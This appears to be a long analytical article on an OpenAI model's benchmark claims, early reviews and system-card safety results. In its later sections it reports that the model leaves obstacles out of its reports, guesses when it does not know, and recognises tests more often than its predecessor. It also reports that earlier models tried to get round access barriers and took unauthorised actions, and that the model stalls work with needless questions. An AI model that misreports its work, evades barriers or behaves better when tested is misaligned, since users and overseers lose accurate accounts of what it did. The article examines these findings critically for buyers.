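OpenAI's announcement charts the scores, but Newsroom America and Rojas report only the differences. The 5.2-point gain could be a rise from 30% to 35.2%, which would leave the model failing most tasks, or from 60% to 65.2%, which would mean it passes almost two in three. Neither account specifies whether the points refer to full passes or average scores. If they are full passes on the 152 public tasks that Sun and colleagues used in June, GPT-6.2 Astra finished about eight more tasks than its predecessor. If they are average scores, it may instead have got slightly further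 on many tasks it still didn't finish.

Fable's result also leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model took over from Fable, as OpenAI itself disclosed. Suppose Fable scored 40% on the other 143 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 45.5% on all 152. If Fable had failed all nine, its score would fall to 37.6%. If it had passed them all, its score would rise to 43.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra would lead by about two points. The missing tasks therefore probably don't change which model is ahead, but they could account for more than half of the gap.

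A bigger source of doubt is the agent's harness, the program that passes files and instructions to the model and carries out its commands. In June, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in Codex but 19.1% in Droid, a rival harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another company's product. Changing the harness moved these models' scores by about as much as OpenAI's reported lead. A firm that runs Fable in a different harness from the one on the leaderboard could see the gap close or widen.

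### What would cut the cost by two-thirds?

OpenAI puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's result at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. An invented job shows how much of such a saving could come from the lower prices alone. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens of new input, rereads 2 million tokens from the cache and writes 50,000 tokens of output. Ignoring the fees for storing text in the cache, the job costs:

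| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| **Total** | | **$5.50** | **$3.60** |

The new prices alone cut the bill by about a third. The model would also have to use only about half as many tokens of each kind to bring the bill below $1.83, a third of the old one.

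Halving the tokens is easier than it sounds, because an agent sends the whole history of the job back to the model at each step. If the job above took 40 steps, and each added 2,500 tokens of new input, the resent history would total 1.95 million tokens, nearly all the cached tokens. With 20 steps, it would total only 475,000. If the new input and output were also halved, the job would cost about $1.59 at the new prices. A model that makes fewer false starts can therefore save a lot of money on long jobs, even if it writes just as much at each step.

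Some of the saving could also come from the harness rather than the model. In June, GPT-5.5's runs on the three sets of tasks cost $570 in Codex and $180 in Cursor, where its overall pass rate was only 3.3 points lower. If OpenAI improved Codex between September and November, a firm that uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software wouldn't get any saving that came from those improvements.

OpenAI reports a larger cost gap with Claude Fable 5.2, which it says GPT-6.2 Astra beat at 5% of the cost. Willison points out that the two models have the same list prices for input and output. Almost all of the gap must therefore come from how many tokens Fable used and how many of them were billed at the lower cached rate.

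The effort setting probably explains much of this. Mowshowitz called the first cost chart in OpenAI's announcement the most extreme, and assumed that OpenAI had shown Fable at its maximum setting for no good reason. He was probably writing about this result, because Agents' Last Exam comes first in his list of the charts. On Harvey's legal tasks, lowering Fable's effort from maximum to medium cut its cost by three-quarters and its pass rate by less than a percentage point. A firm that already runs Fable at a moderate setting would save much less than 95% by switching to Astra.

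Still, OpenAI's cost advantage is probably real, though its size depends on the settings. Anthropic's models were already expensive on this benchmark before OpenAI published its charts. In June, Claude Fable 5 cost $2,402 in Claude Code, more than four times as much as GPT-5.5 in Codex, and passed slightly fewer tasks.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

OpenAI's main scientific result comes from Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Stanford University researchers lead the project with the team behind Terminal-Bench, a software engineering benchmark. Scientists contributed 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. The agent must produce something a program can test, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof.

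The set includes image reconstruction. In an invented example, an agent gets the raw readings from a medical scanner and has to turn them into a picture. One of the scanner's detectors gives false values, but the instructions don't mention it. The agent has to notice the fault, correct for it and save the picture. A program then measures how far the picture is from the right one. A model that knows the theory of scanners well could still fail because it never plotted the readings.

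Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and 70 made it into the first release. Reviewers rejected tasks that the best models of the time could solve easily. The benchmark therefore leaves out the routine part of a scientist's computer work, where a model would do best, so a score doesn't measure the share of that work a model can do.

When the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark came out in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

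Adding nine points to GPT-6 Astra's leaderboard score would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 77%. But Beam AI, a software vendor, gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 64.6%, which would put the new model at about 74%. Published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 differ even more. Anthropic reported 52.6%, according to R&D World, while the leaderboard lists 40%. Because a model's score can vary by more than nine points depending on who runs the test and how, GPT-6.2 Astra's gain means little unless OpenAI tested both of its models the same way.

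The nine-point gain is about six tasks out of 70. The leaderboard lists a margin of 3.2 points either way for GPT-6 Astra's score. If that is one standard error (a measure of how much a score varies by chance) and GPT-6.2 Astra's is similar, the gain is about twice the standard error of the difference between the two scores. A gain that large would rarely occur by chance, though the true improvement could easily be five points or thirteen.

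*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. This outside test confirms the model's position but not the size of its gain.

### The Vals Science Index

OpenAI also claims a record on the Vals Science Index, which Vals AI built to measure how well AI can make scientific discoveries. The index is the average of three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench-Science and BioMysteryBench. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, introduced in *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), tests whether an agent can investigate real biological data.

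Vals AI made the third, MysteryMechanism, in which an agent runs experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. In an invented example, the system is a tank with two species of algae, one of which slowly dies out. The agent can change the light, the temperature and the starting numbers, and rerun the simulation. It might find that the species dies out only when the other is present, even with plenty of food, and conclude that the other poisons it. An agent that changed everything at once would learn much less from each run, so the design of the experiments matters, which is rare in a benchmark.

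Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Vals AI reported these scores:

| Model | Vals Science Index | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | $8.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.7% | Not given |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.6% | $1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.1% | $13.24 |

A new record means that GPT-6.2 Astra scored above 65.1%. However, the two scientific records overlap, because Terminal-Bench-Science makes up a third of the index. If Vals AI also found a nine-point gain on that test, the index would rise by three points, to about 68%, even with no improvement on the other two tests. OpenAI's second record therefore adds less evidence than it appears to.

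The table also suggests that a laboratory on a budget should try a cheaper model first. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much as GPT-6 Astra and scored only 5.5 points lower. The two were practically tied on the biology test, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.63% at $0.37 a test and GPT-6 Astra scored 79.26% at $1.72.

### Is it the best model for scientists?

OpenAI bases its belief that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists on tests of research that an agent can do at a computer. The claim is well supported for that kind of work. The model leads in Artificial Analysis' own ranking, and rivals or academics, rather than OpenAI, wrote much of the test material.

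The claim is weaker for other parts of a scientist's job. Artificial Analysis also tests physics reasoning with a hard subset of problems called CritPt v2, on which Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable also leads in factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. A theoretical physicist who wants help with a derivation may find these results more useful than a record in data analysis.

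The best model also varies by discipline. When Vals AI launched its index, GPT-6 Astra led in the life and mathematical sciences, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in the physical and engineering sciences, and GPT-6.1 Sol shared the lead in the Earth sciences. In November, shortly before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the biology test with 83.70%. GPT-6.2 Astra may have overtaken some of these models since, but a chemist can't choose a model from an average over five sciences.

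Terminal-Bench-Science covers only part of what scientists do. It tests whether agents can carry out technically demanding, time-consuming work, with the aim of giving people more time to choose research questions, form hypotheses, interpret and validate results, and explain their findings. For example, an agent that processes a telescope's data correctly could save an astronomer a week, but the astronomer would still have to decide what to observe.

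These benchmarks also don't involve laboratory work. *SciWorkBench* (2026), from November, is closer to what experimental scientists do. It covers decisions based on raw or imperfect data in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, including how to handle uncertainty and artifacts, which are false signals that an instrument or method creates. Choosing a good experiment is harder to test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste", but adds that the benchmark may really measure experimental design, that the writer Gwern found serious problems with it, and that some leakage may have affected the score.

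Computer security researchers have another reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model for their work, because it refuses some of their requests. OpenAI tightened its safeguards because the model is skilled at hacking, and acknowledges that they restrict some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities.

### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis combines many tests of reasoning, knowledge, science and coding into its Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, and came second to Claude Fable 5.2. It overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). Mowshowitz notes that Fable leads only at its maximum setting and also scores 62 one setting lower. He also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable are level on Epoch AI's index.

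Artificial Analysis also found that, at most levels of spending per task, no other developer's model scored higher than OpenAI's for the same money. This supports OpenAI's claim of lower costs better than the 5% figure does, because that figure depends on one setting of one rival model.

The index doesn't directly measure professional work, so an employer might care more about AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of weeks-long projects. In September, the firm found that GPT-6 Astra had gained about 90 Elo points on this test. Under the usual Elo formula, that means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons with the older model. Artificial Analysis doesn't discuss this test in its article on GPT-6.2 Astra.

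Two other rankings of economically important work have different leaders. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with its gains concentrated in science-heavy fields. It scored 37.6% on the part that SemiAnalysis calls alignment, compared with 9.3% for Fable. Much of the difference came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A hospital or an insurer might care more about this than about the overall ranking. But both scores are low, so a supervisor would still have a lot to catch with either model.

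Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) covers finance, coding, legal and tax work, and weights each sector by its share of the US economy. On 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 70.06%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. GPT-6.2 Astra was either below third place or not yet listed. GPT-6 Astra had ranked seventh on this index while it led the science index.

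Even on this list, overall rank is a poor basis for choosing a model, because the top three are within one point of each other and Fable's average hides large differences between tasks. Shortly after Fable's release, Vals AI's tests ranked it first in financial analysis but 27th out of 84 in tax work, so an accountancy firm that picked the overall leader would have got a mediocre model for tax returns.

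### GDPval

GDPval, named after gross domestic product, is OpenAI's test in which experts choose between a model's files and a professional's. According to *ShellBench* (2026), it covers 44 occupations, and the experts don't know whose work they are looking at. Unlike Agents' Last Exam, GDPval directly compares the model with a person who did the same job. If experts preferred the model's work half of the time, the two would be about equally good on those tasks.

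The method has drawbacks too. Expert graders are expensive, and Sun and colleagues count only about 200 tasks in GDPval, which cover 16 of the 55 fields in their own benchmark. Experts can also judge only what they notice. A grader who doesn't click on the cells could prefer a better-looking spreadsheet with a typed-in tax figure to a plainer one with working formulas.

OpenAI did score GPT-6.2 Astra on an internal benchmark that Mowshowitz lists, presumably the second version of GDPval. Outsiders can't run the test or inspect its tasks, so they can't check whether it is harder or easier than the original, or compare a rival's model on equal terms. They also can't measure the improvement over GPT-6 Astra on the original test, because OpenAI hadn't published a GDPval result for that model either, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in late October. EconoTimes considered the gap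 important because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by performance in economically valuable work.

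## How early users judged the model

OpenAI let some outsiders try GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and several disliked it. Most were judging software work, such as compilers, games and long programming jobs. But many of their complaints concern how the model reports its work and when it stops, which also matters to someone who wants a board deck or a memo.

### What the testers tried

The harshest critic was the software developer Theo Browne, who called GPT-6.2 Astra the worst model release in OpenAI's history, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch's poor reception. His main test was a project to rewrite the TypeScript compiler in Rust, a faster programming language. The compiler checks code written in TypeScript, a language common on websites, and translates it into another form. Browne had already used more than $300,000 worth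 of tokens on the project without any OpenAI model making real progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus then completed it in under two weeks.

GPT-6.2 Astra worked on the compiler for seven days without improving it. It focused on an instruction to make the program smaller, and at one point the compiler ran 56% slower than before. Browne told it to ignore size and work on speed, but four days later it had made no changes.

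This was a single attempt at a very hard project. If Astra started from Opus's finished version, Opus had probably already made the easy improvements. But people usually rewrite a program in Rust to make it faster, so a smaller, slower compiler was no use to Browne.

He also asked for a new level for *Outer Wilds*, a game about exploring space. This was the job that stalled after two hours, because the model had stopped to ask whether one of its checking programs should save a video clip as 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4, a question Browne had no way of answering. He ended up scheduling a second agent to check regularly whether the first was stuck on a question. He also needed another model to explain Astra's reports to him.

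Browne also found the model an excellent reviewer that notices problems other models miss, and said it occasionally comes up with a really original solution. He rated its 3D and game work as world class, its computer use as extraordinary and its code as much cleaner than before. He presumably had it review code, but a law firm might also want a second reader that catches what others overlook.

Dan Shipper, who runs the AI media company Every, found the writing too compressed and said the model often stopped too early. 凤凰网 reports that in his team's tests on real programming work, the model investigated thoroughly and went through every item on the to-do list, but stopped before the key step. It also reports that some of the model's sentences made sense only once the reader reached the last word.

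Matt Shumer, the former head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, advised people not to use the model, calling it basically unusable and saying he didn't want to waste another word on it. He didn't describe what he had tried, so his verdict would carry little weight if he hadn't been so enthusiastic about the previous Astra. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra had won him back and that he would recommend it to almost anyone. He praised it for answering in plain English, understanding what he meant and coping with ambiguity. Other testers found those qualities lacking in GPT-6.2 Astra, so it's hard to attribute his change of mind to a dislike of OpenAI.

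Other testers were more positive. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI at work, found the model uneven but was impressed by a 3D project. The technology analyst Max Weinbach praised the model.

### Which complaints carry over to documents

The compressed writing is the trait that carries over most directly to professional work, because the text is often the product. In an invented example, a board paper includes the line "Q3 cash var: AR lag, non-recurring; cov headroom OK ex-refund." A finance director could probably work out that cash was below plan because customers paid late, and that the company still meets its loan condition. But "ex-refund" could mean that the company meets the condition even without its tax refund, or that it meets the condition apart from some problem with the refund. A wrong guess could lead the director to approve a dividend that the company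 can't afford.

OpenAI had promised that this model would write more direct, specific sentences, but such sentences can still leave out words that a reader needs. OpenAI also promotes the model as using fewer output tokens. The model could save tokens by writing shorter sentences, but it could also do so harmlessly by making fewer false starts.

Early stopping also carries over, and it does more damage when it is harder to notice. A user who asks for ten slides and gets seven can easily see the problem. But if the model reads only thirty-one of the forty leases it was asked to review, its memo may look complete, and someone has to count the leases it cites to find out. Research has no fixed length, so a search that ends too soon is even harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra may already have had this weakness in legal research.

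Questions need more careful judgement, because a good professional also asks them. If the accounts and the draft board paper give different cash balances, the model should ask which is right, because the user may know something it doesn't. But the model could have found out by itself everything Browne knew about the two video files.

Some early testers found that saving tokens doesn't necessarily save time, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). Suppose an analyst starts a job at six in the evening and goes home. If the model stops at eight to ask a needless question about a file name, it waits thirteen hours for an answer. The wait uses almost no tokens, so it would barely affect the cost per task.

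The compiler result is weak evidence about office work, because making a compiler faster takes specialised engineering, and a model could be bad at that but good at formatting a contract. However, the model followed one instruction so far that it damaged something the user cared about more, and that could happen in other work. A lawyer who asks for a shorter memo might get one without the exceptions to the rule, and an accountant who asks for a simpler workbook might lose the checks that catch broken links.

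### OpenAI's reply

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied to the critics on X. According to Keverenge, he said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before the launch and that he thought some reviewers had missed them.

The dates make this plausible for the compiler test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so the changes began on about the 13th or 14th. Browne gave his verdict on launch day. If his eleven days of testing ran without a break, the seven days when the model made the compiler slower ended by the 13th. The last four days, when it changed nothing, may have overlapped with OpenAI's changes, but Browne could have been using an older copy throughout. Rerunning the job with the same instructions on the released version would show how much of the failure was due to the older copy.

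The explanation doesn't cover everything, because Sottiaux and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both acknowledged shortcomings in the model that customers were getting. Sottiaux said that OpenAI still had to improve its creative taste and ease of use. In the message announcing the release, quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would give this priority in its next releases.

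Opinion was still poor ten days later, on 27 November, when Mowshowitz wrote that some people liked the model but most did not. By then Plus and Pro subscribers could use the released version. He was summarising what people had written about the model, not surveying users, and his readers probably include far more programmers than accountants. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks is closer to professional work, but all six models fell short, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to GPT-6.2 Astra.

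Early testers aren't a neutral group either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, complained in September that enthusiasts had been able to try GPT-6 Astra in advance and sceptics had not. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this good marketing that often misleads. If OpenAI chose its November testers in the same way, their reviews would probably be too favourable. That makes the bad reviews harder to dismiss, although reviewers who publish on launch day also get more attention for strong opinions than for mild ones.

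### Why good scores and bad reviews can both be accurate

Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, meaning that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He considers it highly useful when the user can arrange the work so that it needs no wisdom. People who write benchmarks arrange work this way by deciding what counts as success, collecting the files and defining when the job is done, so the model never has to find out what anyone prefers.

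ARC-AGI-3, an extreme example, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trying things. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, and that it needed 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline on the 25 public games. The perfect score came from a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one. Either score shows that it can learn something unfamiliar. But the games respond consistently to each move and make it clear when a level is over, whereas the chair of a board may not know what a deck should emphasise until they have seen a first draft with the wrong emphasis.

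The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing these games may also help explain the complaints about prose. Marcus reproduces posts about them by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the position of a part. This shorthand is an efficient way to keep track of a puzzle, and nobody else has to read it. GPT-6 Astra still wrote to Shumer in plain English, so shorthand in a model's notes doesn't have to appear in its reports, but Shipper's and Browne's experience suggests that with GPT-6.2 Astra it sometimes does.

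Grading by other models can hide that fault. If a criterion in Harvey's legal benchmark requires a memo to identify a change-of-control clause, a few cramped words in a table may be enough, even if a partner would have to reread them to understand them. Mowshowitz thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user intended, and that it therefore often does more than the user asked for. People who grade finished files would notice bad prose, but they don't see how often a user had to restart the agent to get the file.

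The best scores are also low, even when they set records. If a lawyer tried GPT-6.2 Astra on six or seven jobs like Harvey's and found something wrong with nearly all of them, that would be consistent with its record score.

Some critics had expected this pattern before GPT-6.2 Astra existed. In September, Marcus predicted that GPT-6 Astra would do best where a computer can verify the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. That month the programmer Armin Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra work for 35 hours and got nothing of value. Ronacher's *Astra for Coding* (2026) compares the situation to farming that becomes ever more intensive, so that each field yields more but each farmer produces no more than before. He suspects that training rewards a model for finishing long tasks and hardly penalizes it for bad code along the way. This is an outsider's guess, but it would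 explain why a model could finish more benchmark tasks without becoming more useful to work with.

His experience also shows that long, unsupervised jobs went wrong for some users of the previous Astra. The new model may therefore have some of the same problem, even though Shumer found the two models very different.

Companies that use the model in their own products, such as ClickUp and Basis, gave much more positive reports. They have business reasons to be positive, but they also give the model a well-defined job, the right files and instructions that engineers have refined over months. A person who types two sentences into ChatGPT Work provides much less. The companies' praise and the individual testers' complaints can therefore both be accurate, and a firm's own results will depend partly on whether it uses the model more like those companies or more like the individual testers.

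A user can supply some of what is missing. For the board deck, the instructions could include the following:

- Finish all ten slides before stopping, and list any that are incomplete.
- Ask only if two sources disagree or a figure is missing. Choose file names and other working details without asking.
- Write full sentences that a director who hasn't seen the accounts can follow.
- If a slide is too full, move the detail to the notes. Don't delete a warning to save space.

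These instructions target faults that testers described, but the model may not always follow them. The safest approach on a long job is to ask for the first two slides and correct them before the model continues, since a misunderstanding takes less work to fix after ten minutes than after the model has worked all night.

Frequent corrections of this kind may also favour the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Browne predicted that users would get spectacular results from single prompts on the first day, notice the wasted tokens and unfinished code on the second, and be asking by the fifth whether Sol was better than Astra. He thought most people would stop using Astra as their default within two weeks. OpenAI's own figures give users some reason to consider Sol. Newsroom America reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost,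 and that many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model. That test doesn't cover decks or memos, but at Sol's prices a firm can afford to give both models the same assignment and compare how much correction each draft needs.

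## Unreported obstacles and wrong guesses

If the model couldn't open a file and doesn't mention this, the draft may look finished, and the user may not know it needs correcting. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests at release, found this fault about twice as often in GPT-6.2 Astra as in GPT-6 Astra.

### Blocker Deception

In the Blocker Deception test, the model meets an obstacle during a job, such as a missing file, and graders check whether its final answer mentions the obstacle. Suppose a user asks the model to repair a program that calculates delivery charges and test it on last month's orders, but the orders file is missing. The model makes up ten orders, runs the program on them and gets sensible charges. The work is the same whatever the model reports, but it fails if it says "Fixed and tested" and passes if it says "Fixed, but the orders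 file was missing, so I tested it on ten made-up orders".

When GPT-6.2 Astra met an obstacle in a coding task, it left the obstacle out of its report 22.28% of the time, about twice the 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates cover only tasks in which the model met an obstacle, so they don't show how often its reports are misleading overall.

"Deception" is a strong word for this. A final answer may summarise hundreds of steps, so the model has to leave most of them out. A count of omissions doesn't show whether the model hid the missing file or wrongly judged it unimportant, though the user needs to know the file is missing either way.

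Brevity may be part of the cause. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that tell it to be concise. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters. A model that takes this too far could fail to mention a missing file when it cuts routine details, and testers did complain that GPT-6.2 Astra's writing was too compressed. Running the same tasks with an instruction to write longer reports would be a simple test of this explanation.

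OpenAI had measured a similar fault before. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a test called Coding Deception, which counts misleading statements in a model's final report on a coding task, such as a false claim that it has checked something or is still working in the background. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI was using the Blocker Deception test by 7 October, when it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). If the two tests measure roughly the same behavior, GPT-6.2 Astra has lost some, but not all, of the September improvement.

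The rate in ordinary work could be lower or higher than 22%. OpenAI picked the Coding Deception tasks to provoke dishonesty and warned that the results wouldn't match everyday use. The same probably applies to Blocker Deception. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test understates its faults. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the new system card, expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

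### Broken Search Tool

In the Broken Search Tool test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool isn't available. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. Suppose an accountant asks for the current interest rate on overdue tax. The model may remember a rate that has since changed. It passes if it gives the rate it remembers and warns that it couldn't search. It fails without the warning, even if the rate is right.

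OpenAI found that, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Broken Search Tool test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that failures to mention obstacles became more common with the November models in two tests, Blocker Deception and presumably Broken Search Tool. The increase on the search test may be small in absolute terms, because GPT-6 Astra did so well. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 20% of the time, GPT-6 Astra would have failed 2% of the time, and a doubling would take GPT-6.2 Astra only to 4%.

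### Fewer improper actions at work

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other tests of this kind, and it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. According to the September system card, these tasks take place in email, messaging, project management and sales programs. OpenAI makes them difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar files and complicated permissions. In an invented example, a manager asks the model to send "the Hill contract" to the client, but the firm has two clients called Hill. If the model guesses, it could send one client's contract to the other. Every task has a safe way to finish, which here would be to ask which Hill the manager meant.

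OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The September results show how often something went wrong with and without it:

| Improper outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
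| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra had already removed most of the problem, so GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on it by at most 3.4 points on this version of the tasks. Leaked data should worry a law firm or a bank most. It was GPT-6 Astra's most common fault with the policy in place, and the policy didn't reduce it.

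Another September test, Respecting Warnings, put barriers such as "access denied" errors in the model's way. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A model that respects barriers will leave more work undone, which makes honest reporting more important. For example, an agent that can't open a password-protected contract shouldn't search the client's emails for the password, but it has to tell the user that it hasn't read the contract.

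### OpenAI's added instructions

OpenAI says that instructions it added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but "substantially" could describe a wide range of reductions. Halving the rate in coding tasks would bring GPT-6.2 Astra down to about 11%, the same as GPT-6 Astra without the instructions, while cutting it by nine-tenths would bring it down to about 2%.

The confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of improper outcomes but barely changed GPT-6 Astra's, so instructions may not work equally well on every model.

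It's also unclear whether ChatGPT Work, where most lawyers and accountants would use the model, has the instructions that OpenAI added to Codex. It probably has something similar, because OpenAI noted that all of its own products include a standard developer prompt, which gives the model background instructions meant to prevent this kind of behaviour. OpenAI ran its September deception tests without that prompt. Work users also get the confirmation policy and auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run. But both are designed to stop harmful actions, and the model can write a memo that leaves out an unread contract without running a forbidden command.

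Firms that use the model through another company's software have less protection by default, because that company writes the model's instructions. A firm could reasonably ask its supplier what the agent must do when it can't open a file.

### How often the model guesses

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures what a model does when it doesn't know a fact. At its launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, business and health. Models have to answer from memory, without files or a search tool, but they can say that they don't know.

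When GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which people could easily misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

Suppose the model is asked 100 questions and answers 60 correctly (an invented figure). Of the other 40, it guesses wrongly on 59%, or about 24, and admits that it doesn't know the remaining 16. Its error rate across all the questions is therefore about 24%, not 59%. But 24 of the 84 answers it gives are wrong, and they may sound as confident as the correct ones.

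In late October, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This is what those rates would mean if each model also knew 60 of the 100 answers:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of not knowing | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 36 |
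| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 58 |

Real models differ in how much they know, so a model with a higher hallucination rate can still make fewer mistakes. A model that knows 90 of the answers and guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate makes about 6 mistakes, while one that knows only 40 and guesses at Gemini 4 Carbon's rate makes about 7. A buyer should therefore look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

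GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to hallucinate more than its predecessor. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) ("Scores soar, real-world tests flop: the new GPT-6.2 exposes OpenAI's weak spot"), a Chinese article published the day after launch, lists a higher hallucination rate among the model's problems.

Many tests give a point for a right answer and subtract nothing for a wrong one, so a model should always guess. The last column of the table shows the idea behind AA-Omniscience's main score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In professional work, a mistake often does much more harm than a correct answer does good. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

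In Artificial Analysis' run of Harvey's legal assignments, where GPT-6.2 Astra has the client's file, it made up something important in only about one in 17 tasks, far less often than most of its rivals. The 59% figure therefore doesn't mean that it fills its memos with inventions. The danger is greatest when it has no source. If its search tool fails, it has to rely on memory and often guesses. If it also doesn't mention the failed search, the user has no reason to treat the answer as a guess.

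### A contract that would not open

Suppose a buyer is about to pay £30 million for a company that makes laboratory refrigerators. The buyer's law firm is doing due diligence, which means checking the company for hidden problems. A partner at the firm gives the model a folder with the company's twelve largest customer contracts and the seller's one-page summary of them, and asks for a memo on which customers can leave if the company changes hands.

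Eleven of the files open normally. The twelfth, a contract with a hospital group called Northgate, is password-protected. Northgate brings in £3.6 million of the company's £20 million annual revenue.

One version of the memo begins like this:

> We reviewed eleven of the twelve contracts. None of the eleven lets the customer leave because of a change of control. We could not open the Northgate contract because it is password-protected. Northgate accounts for 18% of revenue, so we recommend obtaining the contract before signing.

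Another version begins:

> None of the key customer contracts contains a right to terminate on a change of control. The attached table sets out the position for each customer.

In the second version, the table has twelve rows. The model has filled in Northgate's row from the seller's summary, which doesn't mention a change of control. The memo is shorter, looks more complete and may be right. But if the contract lets Northgate leave, the buyer could lose 18% of the company's revenue soon after the purchase.

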